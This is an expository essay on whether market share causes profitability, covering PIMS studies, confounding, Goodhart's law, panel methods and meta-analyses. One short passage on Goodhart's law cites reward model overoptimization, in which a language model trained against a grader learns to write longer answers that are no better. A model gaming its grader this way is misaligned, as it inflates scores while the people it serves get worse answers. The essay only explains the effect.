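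Earlier studies, including one by Gale, had found that market share raised profitability but had not measured barriers. Porter suggested that share had been a proxy for the barriers in those studies, and that researchers had misread its causal role. If so, a maker of unbranded soap that wins customers from other such makers will have a larger share but no more protection. To earn what the famous brands earn, it would have to build a brand, and much of the cost would come years before the profit.

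### Why rivals might bid away the gain

Richard Rumelt and Robin Wensley raised a different objection in 1981. If share does raise profit, other firms will know this and compete for share until it costs as much as it is worth.

Suppose every kettle maker knows that one point of market share will bring $100,000 of extra profit over the years, in today's money. A firm that can win a point with $40,000 of discounts and advertising should do so. But its rivals can make the same calculation, and as they spend to defend their own customers and win others, each point becomes more expensive. Firms have a reason to keep spending more until a point costs about $100,000, when winning it brings no net gain. If they are unsure what share is worth, the firm that overestimates it most will often win the point and lose money.

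This explanation fits the surveys well. Firms usually charge discounts and advertising against profit in the year they pay for them, and PIMS did not count this spending as investment. A firm that won share through an expensive campaign would therefore report higher profits afterward on roughly the same investment per dollar of sales. In a survey, high-share businesses would have a high ROI, and their share would have raised it, even though they had only broken even on buying that share.

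Competition for market share must have been fierce in the 1970s, when consultants were giving the same advice to companies across American industry. Rumelt and Wensley used PIMS data to test whether gains in share were still profitable. Their argument is weaker where firms don't compete on equal terms, for example when a rival is short of cash or slow to notice that a new market is growing.

Wernerfelt (1986), in *The Relation Between Market Share and Profitability*, held that gaining share can still be a way to make a profit. He offered a simplified model as a reference point for managers, since he thought real markets were too complex and changeable for precise prescriptions. In the kettle example, building share is profitable for a firm that can win a point for less than $100,000 after its rivals have responded. A firm with a better kettle might spend only $60,000, because customers need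 less persuading, and keep the other $40,000, while a firm with an ordinary kettle would keep nothing. An owner should therefore ask both how much share is worth and what advantage the firm has in competing for it.

### A worked example of a common cause

A small model shows how a strong correlation can coexist with a weak direct effect. Let *Z* be the quality of a business, including its products and its management, and let *U* be everything else that affects its share, such as its prices and its luck. *Z* and *U* are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Share and ROI, both in percentage points, are:

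Share = 20 + 8*Z* + 6*U*

ROI = 12 + 0.1 × Share + 5*Z* + noise

The noise is unrelated to the other variables and averages zero. The average business has a share of 20 per cent and an ROI of 14 per cent. The direct effect of share is 0.1, so ten extra points of share add one point of ROI if quality stays the same.

A researcher who can see only share and ROI will fit a straight line through the data. Its slope is the covariance of share and ROI divided by the variance of share.

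- The variance of share is 8² + 6² = 100.
- The covariance of *Z* with share is 8, because *Z* enters share with a weight of 8 and is unrelated to *U*.
- The covariance of ROI with share is 0.1 × 100 + 5 × 8 = 50.
- The slope is 50/100 = 0.5, which is the same as 0.1 + 5 × 8/100.

The researcher finds five points of ROI for every ten points of share, the same ratio as in the 1975 PIMS article. Four of the five points come from quality, because businesses with a share of 30 per cent have an average *Z* of 0.8, and 5 × 0.8 = 4.

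Now suppose that an average business cuts its prices and raises its share from 20 to 30 per cent. The price cut is part of *U*, so *Z* stays at 0. Before counting the revenue lost to lower prices, ROI rises from 14 per cent to 15 per cent (12 + 0.1 × 30), a gain of one point instead of five. The kettle maker has sales of $1.25 for every dollar of investment. A business with the same ratio loses about 1.25 points of ROI for every 1 per cent it takes off its prices, so even a 1 per cent cut would lower ROI by more than the extra ten points of share would raise it.

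Gaining share by improving the business works much better. To gain ten points of share through quality alone, *Z* has to rise by 1.25. ROI then rises by 1 point through share and by 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 points directly, a total of 7.25 before subtracting the cost of the improvement. The researcher's slope of 0.5 is a weighted average of the returns per point of share in the two cases. Quality accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in share and other influences for 36 per cent, so the slope is 0.64 × 0.725 + 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.5. The regression therefore underestimates the return to a firm that gains share by improving and greatly overestimates the return to a firm that gains it by cutting prices.

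If the researcher could measure *Z* exactly and compare businesses of equal quality, the slope would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If managers instead rated the quality of their own businesses, and half of the variation in their ratings were random error, controlling for the ratings would lower the slope only to about 0.39.

The numbers are invented to match the PIMS slope, so they aren't evidence that the true direct effect is 0.1. If ROI were 4 + 0.5 × Share + noise, with no separate effect of quality, the researcher would find the same slope and average ROI, but a price cut that raised share by ten points would raise ROI by the full five points, before subtracting the cost of the cut. The researcher can't tell from a cross-section of share and ROI which of the two cases is true.

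### Four ways for a target to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes causal, regressional, extremal and adversarial versions of the problem.

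The price cut in the worked example is a case of causal Goodhart. Share and ROI are correlated, but a firm that raises only its share leaves the main cause of ROI unchanged. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this mistake to carrying an umbrella to make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI with the same structure. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so an automatic grader may learn to reward length. A language model trained to get high grades will then write longer answers that are no better.

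Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways to intervene. In metric manipulation, someone changes only the measure, as when a teacher alters the grades. Cutting prices comes close to this, although it also has a small direct benefit and a cost of its own. Someone may instead act on the shared cause, which here means improving the business. Share and ROI then both rise, but share becomes a worse guide to ROI. If every business in the worked example raised *Z* to the same level, their shares would differ only because of *U*, and the slope would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. An owner who kept using the old slope would expect far too much from any further gain in share.

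Regressional Goodhart affects people who choose among existing businesses. An investor who buys businesses with a share of 40 per cent, two standard deviations above the mean, is selecting partly for quality and partly for the other things that affect share. In the worked example, the quality of these businesses is on average only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. An investor who assumed it was as exceptional as their share would expect an ROI of 26 per cent and get 24. The regression line already allows for this and correctly predicts 24, but that allowance does not keep it from misleading someone who changes a business's share.

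In extremal Goodhart, pursuing a target takes a business outside the range in which the relationship held. A straight line fitted to businesses with shares between 5 and 40 per cent is weak evidence about profitability at 80 per cent. Schwalbach found that ROI fell above a share of 65 to 70 per cent, which suggests that dominant firms face this risk. They may also attract the attention of competition regulators. The risk is small for a business that wants to grow from 10 to 15 per cent.

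Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and that people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a manager with a bonus for market share can raise the reported share by defining the market more narrowly, and the owner may not notice.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as someone optimises harder, the four problems tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. With market share, the adversarial kind can appear much earlier, because this trick takes little ingenuity. The causal and adversarial kinds are the main dangers for an ordinary business with a share target.

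### Choosing high-share businesses and creating them

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study mathematically how hard someone can optimise a proxy before it stops being useful. They treat the proxy as the true goal plus an error, then examine whether a higher proxy score still goes with more of the goal among the options that score highest.

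The answer depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are rare, the proxy loses its value very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If very large errors are much more common, the options with the highest scores may be mostly those with the largest errors. Among these options, the correlation between the proxy and the goal can even become negative, so stricter selection makes the result worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law.

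They also give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when large errors are common. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, choosing more narrowly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The correlation between market share and return is far lower. In Ravenscraft's data, share and sixteen other characteristics together explained at most a fifth of the variation in returns, so the correlation between share and return can't have been above about 0.45. The surveys don't show whether the errors in share are of the dangerous kind.

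El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assumed that the error is unrelated to the goal. That assumption is doubtful for market share, because the error in judging profitability by share may differ between well-run and badly run businesses. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. They found a "benign" outcome when goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. In that case, the correlation between proxy and goal fades among those scoring highest on the proxy, but stricter selection still yields more of the goal.

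They also found a case in which selection drives the goal to its minimum. In that case, very large errors are fairly common and occur mostly when the goal is low. A business example would be an industry in which the firms with the very largest shares were selling at a loss to get them. An investor who bought the market leader in such an industry would do worse than one who chose a business at random.

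If *Z*, *U* and the noise are normally distributed, the worked example falls under the benign case. An investor who insists on a higher share gets half a point more ROI for every extra point of share, at least within the range where the straight line holds. But a manager in the same industry who raises share by cutting prices gains only a tenth of a point of ROI for every extra point of share, minus the cost of the cuts.

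The two results differ because both papers model optimisation mainly as selecting options that already have high scores. A business that already has a high share usually has the quality that produced it. A manager or an AI agent with a share target, however, has to change the share of one particular business. The benign result is therefore good news for an investor choosing among businesses, but it doesn't reassure an owner who sets a share target.

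El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider one case of intervention, a simulated recommendation algorithm whose suggestions change what its user likes. Even in this simple setting, optimising the measure eventually harmed the true goal. They warn that tests on fixed data can't reveal such problems, because the data don't react to the algorithm. The PIMS surveys are fixed data in the same sense. To estimate what a price cut would achieve, a researcher needs data on how profits changed at businesses whose share changed while their quality did not.

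## Studies over time: removing the hidden causes

In the early 1980s researchers began tracking the same businesses over several years to see whether ROI rose when share rose. PIMS suited this work because its members supplied four years of figures for each business. The early results suggested that share itself did little to raise profit. Several later studies found that it did, at least under some conditions, and much of the debate since has been about which equations to trust.

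### Comparing a business with itself

For one business in year *t*, write:

ROIₜ = *a* + *b* × Shareₜ + *F* + *P*ₜ

Here *a* is the same for every business, and *b* is the direct effect of share, which the researchers wanted to know. *F* stands for hidden advantages that stay the same throughout the study, such as a good location. *P* stands for hidden advantages that come and go, such as a talented manager or a lucky product launch. When businesses with large shares also tend to have these advantages, an estimate of *b* from a single-year survey includes the advantages' effects as well.

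Differencing removes *F*. The researcher subtracts last year's equation from this year's:

ROIₜ − ROIₜ₋₁ = *b* × (Shareₜ − Shareₜ₋₁) + (*P*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁)

*F* drops out because it is the same in both years. Suppose two companies make kettles in an industry where ten points of share add one point of ROI. One makes an ordinary kettle and the other a better one.

| Business | Share, year 1 | Share, year 2 | ROI, year 1 | ROI, year 2 |
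|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kettle | 20% | 24% | 14.0% | 14.4% |
| Better kettle | 28% | 26% | 19.8% | 19.6% |

In year 1, the maker of the better kettle has eight more points of share and 5.8 more points of ROI, or more than seven points of ROI for every ten of share. Following each business over time gives the right answer, which is one point of ROI for every ten of share. One business gained four points of share and 0.4 points of ROI, and the other lost two points of share and 0.2 points of ROI.

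A related method, fixed-effects estimation, subtracts each business's average over all the years instead of last year's figure. Both methods discard every permanent difference between businesses. A firm that has held 40 per cent of its market for decades, and earns a high return because of it, contributes almost nothing to the estimate of *b* because its share barely moves during the study.

Differencing also leaves *P* in the equation. If a magazine names a kettle the best of the year, its maker will sell more and need fewer discounts, so the maker's share and ROI will rise together even if share has no effect of its own. Differencing doesn't remove reverse causation, from profit to share, either. Anterasian and Phillips found some evidence of this. When new technology or regulation disrupted an industry, more profitable businesses sometimes did better at holding or gaining share, perhaps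 because they had money to adapt, though this did not happen in every type of business.

### Last year's profit as a stand-in

Researchers can't observe *P*, but last year's ROI contains information about it. A business that earned more than its share would predict probably had some hidden help, and part of that help may still be there. Suppose a fraction *r* of each such advantage survives into the next year, so that *P*ₜ = *r* × *P*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ, where *v*ₜ is this year's new luck. Subtracting *r* times last year's equation from this year's gives:

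ROIₜ = (1 − *r*)(*a* + *F*) + *r* × ROIₜ₋₁ + *b* × Shareₜ − *r* × *b* × Shareₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ

Last year's ROI now stands in for the old luck, and only the new luck remains. This is the same as differencing if *r* is 1, but if *r* is smaller, some of *F* stays in the equation and can still distort the estimate.

The method can also remove too much, because last year's ROI may already include some of the benefit of a larger share. Consider an industry where share pays off slowly and nothing is hidden:

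ROIₜ = constant + 0.8 × ROIₜ₋₁ + 0.1 × Shareₜ

If each point of market share adds 0.1 points of ROI in the same year, and 0.8 of each year's ROI carries over to the next, a business that permanently gains ten points of share will earn one extra point of ROI in the first year, 1.8 in the second and 2.4 in the third. The gain will eventually approach five points. A researcher who counts only the same-year effect, and attributes the carryover to lasting management skill, will miss four-fifths of the eventual benefit.

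*Panel Data*, Chamberlain's handbook chapter on the statistics of repeated observations, has a section on this problem titled "Serial correlation or partial adjustment?" Serial correlation here means that hidden influences persist from year to year, and partial adjustment means that profit responds slowly to a change. The two explanations imply different coefficients on last year's share. In this example, the coefficient should be −0.08 (minus 0.8 times 0.1) if hidden influences persist, and zero if profit adjusts slowly. The difference is hard to detect in practice because most businesses have nearly the same share this year as last.

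### Changes in share from outside

New luck, *v*, can still raise share and profit in the same year. To remove its influence, researchers look for an instrument, something that changes a business's share but has no other connection with its ROI. They use only the part of the change in share that the instrument predicts.

Good instruments for market share are rare. If a flood closes a competitor's factory, the kettle maker will gain customers without getting better at making kettles. But kettles will also be scarcer for a while, so it may be able to raise its price, which would increase its ROI for a reason other than its larger share. An estimate of share's effect based on the flood would therefore include the effect of the shortage.

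A common substitute is the business's own share in an earlier year, which this year's luck can't have affected. This works only if the equation already accounts for longer-lasting advantages, since a skilled management team will have raised last year's share as well. Past share is also little help in predicting changes in share, such as whether a firm that had 25 per cent of the market last year will gain or lose customers this year, so the resulting estimate of *b* may be very imprecise.

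### Chance, and a much smaller effect

Rumelt and Wensley made an early attempt of this kind with PIMS data, in a 1980 working paper, "In Search of the Market Share Effect", and an article the following year. They tested whether chance alone could explain the link between share and profit, as in Mancke's model, and could not reject that explanation. The most famous pattern in the PIMS data could therefore have arisen even if gaining share brought no benefit, though the test did not show that share has no effect.

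Wensley made a broader point in 1982, which Dickinson (2006) quotes at length in *The Invalidity of Profit=f(Market Share) PIMS Validation of Marketing Games*. The equation behind the PIMS "par" mixed accounting identities with possible causes, might have left out important variables and probably contained measurement errors. Wensley thought it very risky to use the weights of individual variables to decide what to maximise. The par could still forecast well, since errors in the separate weights may cancel out in the total, but a manager who acts on a single weight is exposed to the full error in that weight.

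Jacobson and Aaker (1985), in *Is market share all that it's cracked up to be?*, tried to measure how much of the correlation was causal. They also used PIMS data, and they included earlier ROI to represent lasting influences that the questionnaire had missed. They concluded that a large part of the association came from common causes. They found the direct effect to be much smaller than earlier studies had indicated and called it "relatively minor". They did not dismiss the experience curve or economies of scale, which researchers had observed thousands of times, but pointed out that these effects are neither universal nor automatic.

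Dickinson calls Jacobson and Aaker's work the most damning evidence against the share effect, and notes that their estimate was 21 standard deviations below the commonly cited one. If the commonly cited figure was the 1975 slope of 0.5, and their estimate was above zero, one standard deviation was at most about 0.024. Random variation between samples therefore can't explain the gap. But the figure of 21 assumes that their equation was correct. An equation that removes real benefits of share along with the hidden causes can produce a precise estimate that is far too low, and later critics argued largely that Jacobson and Aaker's equation did this.

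Two years later, in *The PIMS Principles*, Buzzell and Gale still maintained that share had a strong effect on profitability, even after controlling for quality and some 20 other market factors. This did not answer Jacobson and Aaker, who were concerned about unmeasured factors.

### An effect close to zero

Jacobson went further in 1988, in *Distinguishing among Competing Theories of the Market Share Effect*. He estimated a reduced form, an equation that predicts profit using only variables that the same year's events could not have influenced. The coefficients on market share were indistinguishable from zero. He concluded that the correlation between share and ROI arose mainly because researchers had not controlled for hidden factors that affect both in the same year and continue to affect ROI afterwards. His results were consistent with a model in which share has no direct effect, and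 he could see no plausible model with a substantial effect that would produce them.

A reduced form can miss a real effect of share on ROI. In the simplest case, a business keeps a fraction *k* of its share from one year to the next, apart from random gains and losses. Replacing this year's share with *k* times last year's in the equation with lagged ROI gives last year's share a coefficient of *b* × (*k* − *r*). This is zero if *b* is zero, which was Jacobson's reading, but also if *k* equals *r*, meaning that share and the hidden advantages fade at the same rate. With *b* at 0.5, *k* at 0.95 and *r* at 0.8, the coefficient would be only 0.075, which a noisy sample could easily hide.

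So even in this simple case, a fairly large direct effect could look small in the data. But the two rates would have to be nearly equal, which would be something of a coincidence, and researchers can check this because the data show how quickly share and ROI change. The result is therefore real evidence against a large effect, though weaker than the phrase "indistinguishable from zero" may suggest.

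In 1990 Jacobson extended the argument from market share to business strategy in general. In *Unobservable Effects and Business Performance* he listed corporate culture, access to scarce resources, management skill and luck as factors that might largely determine success but that researchers had almost entirely ignored. Using PIMS data, he found that leaving them out biased the estimated effects of strategy upward. He thought their influence was pervasive enough to invalidate many of the conclusions in the earlier literature. The sponsors of PIMS had been drawing such conclusions from the database for nearly two decades.

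*Marketing Science* published two comments alongside the article, one by Buzzell, who had the most reason to defend PIMS, and one by William Boulding of Duke University, titled "Do Fixed Effects Matter?" The answer matters in practice. If controlling for permanent differences hardly changes the estimates, the old surveys were a reasonable guide, but if it changes them a great deal, researchers still have to show that they removed only the hidden causes and not some of the benefits of share. In his own work with Richard Staelin, which began to appear the same year, Boulding accepted the need for such controls but reached a less negative conclusion than Jacobson did.

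### Conditions under which share pays

Boulding and Staelin (1990), in *Environment, Market Share, and Market Power*, estimated separate equations for a firm's average price and average cost instead of one equation for ROI. Both equations included the previous year's share, the change in share since then and market conditions, and both controlled for unobserved factors. Boulding and Staelin also let the effects of share vary with market conditions, whereas a single value of *b* assumes that ten points of share are worth the same in every market.

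Firms with high shares got no extra benefit from market power unless their customers had little bargaining power. A kettle maker that sells to thousands of small shops may be able to use its leading position to charge more. One that sells mostly to three supermarket chains probably can't, because any of them could drop it. Market conditions and recent changes in share affected prices and costs more than the level of share did.

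Changes in share matter because two firms that each hold 30 per cent of a market may be in very different positions if one held 30 per cent a year ago and the other held 20. The second firm may still be offering the discounts that won its new customers, or paying overtime to supply them. A survey that compares only levels of share will not show this difference.

For most firms in the sample, profit did not always rise as share steadily increased. Paul Bloom and Philip Kotler had argued in 1975 that a company should look for its optimal share and try to reduce its share if it had passed that point. Boulding and Staelin's results are consistent with that advice. An instruction to maximise share has no stopping point, so following it would take such a firm past the share at which its profit is highest.

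Boulding and Staelin's next article, *A Look on the Cost Side* (1993), was more favourable to market share. They estimated separate cost equations for purchasing, production and marketing, and controlled for three kinds of unobserved factor: permanent ones, ones that affect a single year, and ones that fade gradually. These correspond roughly to *F*, *v* and *P* above, so the article answered most of Jacobson's objection to earlier work. They found that a larger share can often lower average costs, but only when a department has both the ability and the motivation to take advantage of it.

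A company that places large orders can demand discounts from its suppliers. But if the company faces little competitive pressure, its buyers may see no reason to press for them, and then its size will not lower its costs. This explains how the average effect of market share could be small even if some firms benefit a good deal. Before spending money on growth, an owner can check whether anyone in the company would use the extra bargaining power.

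Boulding and Staelin then looked for the same pattern in spending on research and development. Their 1995 paper, *Identifying Generalizable Effects of Strategic Actions on Firm Performance*, found that only firms with high ability and motivation were able to raise prices after such spending. They took this as evidence that the condition applies to strategic actions in general, and argued that PIMS allows researchers to deal with the main obstacles to such generalisations. Five years earlier, Jacobson had concluded nearly the opposite from the same database.

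This result calls for some caution because an equation with many combinations of share and market conditions is more likely to produce a positive result by chance. The researchers also inferred ability and motivation from a firm's circumstances, since PIMS did not ask purchasing managers how hard they bargained. A similar pattern in research spending makes it less likely that the first result was an accident, but both results come from PIMS and from the same two researchers.

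### Profit and its parts

The most technical dispute was over using components of ROI to explain ROI itself, an error that Farris and Parry had already pointed out. In 1992, they and Kusum Ailawadi gave a general account of the resulting bias in *Structural Analysis of Models with Composite Dependent Variables*, and argued that it explained Jacobson and Aaker's low estimate.

The kettle maker's accounts can illustrate the bias. Suppose ten extra points of share reduce purchases by $2 for every $100 of sales, and reduce other costs by $1. The return on sales then rises by three percentage points. Purchases are a component of profit, so the accounts must satisfy:

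Return on sales = 100 − purchases − other costs

If the researcher includes purchases in the equation, the coefficient on share measures the effect of share when purchases stay the same. The coefficient on purchases captures the $2 saving, so the coefficient on share includes only the other $1. At the kettle maker's ratio of sales to investment, 1.25, the estimated effect of share on ROI falls from 3.75 points to 1.25 points, even though no cause is hidden and every number is accurate.

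The 1.25 figure is correct, but it measures only part of the benefit of gaining share because it leaves out the effect that comes through purchases. A researcher could recover the rest by estimating how share affects purchases and adding that effect back.

In his 1993 reply, *Composite Dependent Variables and the Market Share Effect*, Jacobson agreed that the 1985 model contained components of ROI and was open to this bias. But he argued that Farris, Parry and Ailawadi had measured the bias incorrectly, because their equations for the separate components did not follow from the original equation for ROI. He estimated versions of the model without the problem to see how much the bias had mattered, and proposed a way to study the components separately while still controlling for unobserved factors.

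After this exchange, nobody could treat the 1985 estimate as a clean measure of the total effect of share, but the problem of hidden causes remained. A researcher who keeps every component of ROI out of the equation can still confuse the effect of share with the effect of good management.

Ailawadi, Farris and Parry studied the hidden causes in a 1999 article subtitled "Observing the Effect of Unobserved Variables". An unobserved factor such as management skill can raise ROI only by changing some item in the accounts, so they looked for the items that such factors changed. They traced the effect to lower purchase costs.

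The low purchase costs of high-share businesses in the 1975 survey may therefore come partly from skilful buying as well as from bulk discounts. A firm that grows by cutting its prices won't acquire that skill. Boulding and Staelin had found that share itself can lower costs where a department is able and motivated to use it, so each explanation may hold in some firms. An owner can get some idea of which applies by asking suppliers what they would charge for a larger order.

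### Why the estimates may be too low

Subtracting one year's figures from another's removes most of the real variation in share but keeps the reporting errors. Suppose true shares differ between businesses with a standard deviation of ten points, but a typical business's share changes by only about two points a year. Suppose also that managers' reports are off by about two points, with a fresh error each year. In a single-year survey, real differences account for 100/104, or 96 per cent, of the variance in reported share, so a true effect of 0.5 will appear as 0.48.

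In the differenced data, the true changes have a variance of 4, and the errors from both years add a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. Real changes make up only a third of the total variance, so the same effect of 0.5 will appear as 0.17. A researcher could easily conclude that two-thirds of the correlation had been spurious, even though all of it was causal.

Comparing years further apart helps, because real changes add up and the errors don't. In this example, if each year's change were independent of the last, the true changes over three years would have a variance of 12, and the estimate would rise to 0.30. PIMS has four years of data per business, so the longest possible gap is three years.

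If a manager overstates a business's share by five points every year, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts one year's share from the next. But a manager who counts only premium kettles may double the reported share. Every change in share then doubles too, which halves the estimated effect. Errors may also be related to success, for instance if profitable specialists define their markets more narrowly than other firms do. *Linear Panel Regression Models with Non-Classical Measurement Error*, which is about company investment, explains that common corrections fail when errors don't behave like random noise, and develops an alternative.

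Farris and Moore describe how Markus Christen and Hubert Gatignon tested differencing on artificial data they had created, in which they knew the true relationship between share and profit. The differencing methods that other researchers commonly used underestimated that relationship. This shows that the problem can occur in practice as well as in theory. How much it affected the PIMS estimates depends on how closely the artificial businesses resembled the real ones.

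The timing of costs adds another downward bias. The kettle maker earns $1.2 million on an investment of $8 million. If it spends $300,000 on a campaign that wins customers worth $100,000 of profit a year, its share rises that year, but its profit falls to $1 million and its ROI drops from 15 to 12.5 per cent. The next year its share stays at the new level, profit rises to $1.3 million, and ROI reaches 16.25 per cent. A comparison of yearly changes would show ROI falling when share rises and rising when share stays the same, although the campaign increases annual profit from the second year on.

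Slow benefits have a similar effect. A larger order may lower the price of parts within months, but a leading brand may take a decade to win the trust of shops and customers. Four years of data can't show much of that slower benefit, and over so short a period chance can dominate any single company's record. Dickinson calculated the correlation between share and profit for each company in a marketing game that students played over nine rounds. Within one part of the market, the companies' correlations covered almost the whole range from −1 to +1. Much of that spread could be luck, because each correlation was based on only nine observations.

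Annacker and Hildebrandt, working in Germany, later used longer records and a different method. In *Unobservable effects in structural models of business performance* (2002), they built a system of equations for product quality, share and profitability, and added unobserved influences one step at a time. When they controlled for persistent hidden factors, share and quality both remained statistically significant. This rules out a zero effect if the model is right, but statistical significance doesn't measure the size of an effect. The American Marketing Association's *JM Insights in the Classroom* (2019) summarises a pooling of almost 90 studies, in which the average effect of share is positive but small.

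Hildebrandt and Temme repeated the analysis in a 1983 article by Lynn Phillips, Dae Chang and Buzzell, using six years of PIMS data where the original had used data from two points in time. They estimated the main relationships while allowing for several kinds of hidden factor. They argue that strong relationships have disappeared in only a few studies that controlled for such factors, and that the method may have caused some of those disappearances.

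### What the hidden factors are

In all of these equations, the unobserved factor is whatever the measured variables do not explain. Jacobson's list includes factors as different as corporate culture and luck, which PIMS did not record. Anterasian and Phillips complained that attributing the link between share and profit to luck or skill gives managers little guidance. The equations do not show how much of the link comes from luck and how much from skill, which a company can improve by hiring better managers.

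A finding that market share has little direct effect on profitability can be useful even if the real cause is unknown. It gives an owner a reason not to spend money on gaining share, just as a doctor can stop prescribing a drug that doesn't work before anyone knows what will.

It is harder to be sure that a hidden factor is a common cause at all. A company that has led its market for thirty years may have a famous brand that brings in both customers and high margins. The brand hardly changes during a four-year study, so it is part of *F* and differencing removes it. Four years of accounts don't show whether the company became the leader because it had a good brand or the brand became famous because the company had led for so long. In the first case, removing the brand is correct. In the second, differencing removes one of the main benefits of market share.

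## Meta-analyses and measured mechanisms

By the early 1990s researchers had published hundreds of widely differing estimates of how market share relates to profitability. A meta-analysis pools such estimates to find their average and learn why they differ. Two large meta-analyses, in 1993 and 2018, found a small positive average. Researchers have since tried to measure the steps between a larger share and a higher profit, such as a leading firm's power over prices.

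### What pooling can repair

Suppose 100 researchers each survey a different sample of businesses from the industry in the earlier worked example, where the direct effect of share is 0.1 points of ROI per point of share. None of them measures quality, so each estimate comes out near 0.5, give or take 0.1 for chance. Averaging all 100 estimates largely cancels the chance errors, so the result will typically lie within about 0.01 of 0.5. The average is ten times as precise as a single survey but still about five times the direct effect. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Meta-Analyses* (2017) notes that systematic bias in the pooled studies typically biases the pooled estimate.

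Pooling is more useful when the studies use different methods. If half the researchers had measured quality accurately, their estimates would average 0.1 and the others' would average 0.5, and the gap would show that quality was the missing cause. Meta-analysts therefore record each study's features, such as its data and control variables, and test which ones are associated with larger or smaller estimates. This doesn't help with a cause that none of the studies measured.

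Many meta-analyses give more weight to studies with smaller margins of error. Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research*, show that this can make the combined estimate worse, because the margin of error in observational research depends partly on the researcher's choice of method. In studies of market share, a simple survey gives a narrow margin, while differencing or a weak instrument gives a wide one. Weighting by precision would therefore favour the studies that do least to control for hidden causes.

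### The first pooling

Szymanski, Bharadwaj and Varadarajan (1993), in *An Analysis of the Market Share-Profitability Relationship*, pooled 276 estimates from 48 studies. The average elasticity was about 0.20, meaning 1 per cent more market share went with about 0.2 per cent more profitability.

Two features of the studies made the most difference: whether the profit equation included intangible factors specific to the firm, such as its managers' skill, and whether the data came from PIMS. Szymanski and colleagues concluded that when a study included these factors, or used businesses from outside PIMS, the average relationship could be an artefact.

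The common-cause critics had predicted the result for intangible factors, and Jacobson's near-zero estimates came from equations of this kind. The result doesn't prove the critics right, because a large share may itself produce some intangible factors, such as a famous brand.

The PIMS result is harder to interpret. The PIMS data may overstate the relationship, for instance because successful specialists defined their markets narrowly. But many studies outside PIMS used company-wide averages, as Coate did, and averaging would weaken the measured relationship even if the true effect were the same.

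### The second pooling

Edeling and Himme's *When Does Market Share Matter?* (2018) repeated the meta-analysis with 863 elasticities from 89 studies and found an average of 0.132. The studies came from six continents and appeared between 1972 and 2017, according to the University of Cologne's *When does market share play a role?* The average may have fallen from 0.20 because of better methods, changes in the economy or a different selection of studies, but we can't tell which from the two averages alone.

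The elasticities also vary considerably around the average. Edeling and Himme report in their summary for managers, *Why Being #1 May Not Be the Best Path to Profitability*, that 18 per cent were negative. They tested 27 factors that might explain the differences. Elasticities were 0.13 higher for firms that sell to consumers than for firms that sell to both consumers and businesses, and about 0.25 higher than for firms that sell only to businesses. Since the overall average was 0.13, market share may do little for the profitability of a typical firm that sells only to businesses. One possible reason is that corporate buyers use competitive bidding and are less impressed by a popular brand.

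Elasticities were highest in industries where the average market share was neither very small nor very large. They were lower in the United States than in Western Europe or emerging markets, though they had been falling in Western Europe. Recessions were associated with lower elasticities in the United States and higher ones in non-Western economies.

Edeling and Himme were surprised to find that the market's growth rate made no clear difference to the elasticity. Growth was central to the growth-share matrix mainly because share is easier to win in a growing market, and the elasticity doesn't measure how hard share is to win.

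With 27 factors and only 89 studies, it is easy to mistake the effect of one factor for that of another. In the 2018 results, for example, share appeared to matter less for service firms than for manufacturers, but Bhattacharya and colleagues later found that 92 per cent of the service firms in the pooled sample were banks. In their own data, they could reproduce the result by using only banks, for which a larger share went with lower efficiency and lower profit. In other services, share was more strongly associated with profit than in manufacturing.

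Edeling and Himme also compared market share with brands and customer relationships, which marketing managers also try to build. The average elasticity was 0.33 for brands and 0.72 for customer relationships. They suggested dividing marketing budgets in proportion to the three elasticities, with 61 per cent for customer relationships, 28 per cent for brands and 11 per cent for share.

This advice goes further than the evidence. The elasticities measure how much performance changes when a brand becomes 1 per cent stronger, but a budget should also depend on what that 1 per cent costs. The brand and customer figures appear to come from a separate meta-analysis, *Marketing's Impact on Firm Value*, which pooled effects on stock-market value, whereas many of the share studies used accounting profit. Brands have a common-cause problem too, since a better kettle will improve both the maker's reputation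 and its profit.

### Comparing an elasticity with a slope

The 1975 PIMS figure of 0.5 and the 2018 figure of 0.13 can't be compared directly, so they don't show that the effect of share has shrunk to about a quarter. The 1975 figure is a slope, in points of ROI per point of share, while the 2018 figure is a percentage change per 1 per cent change in share. Comparing them requires the share and ROI of a specific business.

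The kettle maker has a revenue share of 25 per cent and an ROI of 15 per cent. If it gains ten points, its share rises to 35 per cent, or 1.4 times its original level. With the newer elasticity of 0.132, ROI rises by a factor of 1.4^0.132, or about 1.045, from 15 to 15.7 per cent. For this business, that gain of 0.7 points is about one-seventh of the five points that the 1975 slope predicts.

A rival with the same ROI but a 5 per cent share would triple its share by gaining ten points. The same elasticity predicts that its ROI would rise by 2.3 points, nearly half the gain predicted by the 1975 slope. These conversions are rough because the pooled elasticities mix ROI with return on sales, stock returns and other measures.

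The conversion also gives a rough idea of how much hidden bias would produce the pooled average. *Sensitivity Analysis of Causal Treatment Effect Estimation for Clustered Observational Data* (2023) calculates this for a meta-analysis of body weight in middle age and later dementia, and finds that an average bias of 0.17 across the studies, on the scale they used, could explain away the apparent effect. For market share, an average bias of 0.132 would explain away the whole elasticity.

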